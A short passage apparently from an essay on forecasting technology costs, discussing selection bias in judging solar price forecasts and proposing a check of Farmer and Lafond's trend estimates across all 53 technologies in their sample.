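Researchers also had good reason to forecast solar power because it was improving quickly. If part of that speed was luck, prices should later have fallen more slowly than the trend, but module prices fell faster. So this choice probably didn't make the forecasts look better than they were. A bigger problem is that people are more likely to revisit a forecast for a famous success than one for a chemical whose price stopped falling.

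Farmer and Lafond published the drift and volatility of every technology in their sample. Researchers could use these figures to forecast prices from the end of each record, then compare the forecasts with the latest prices for all 53 technologies, including those whose progress has since stopped.
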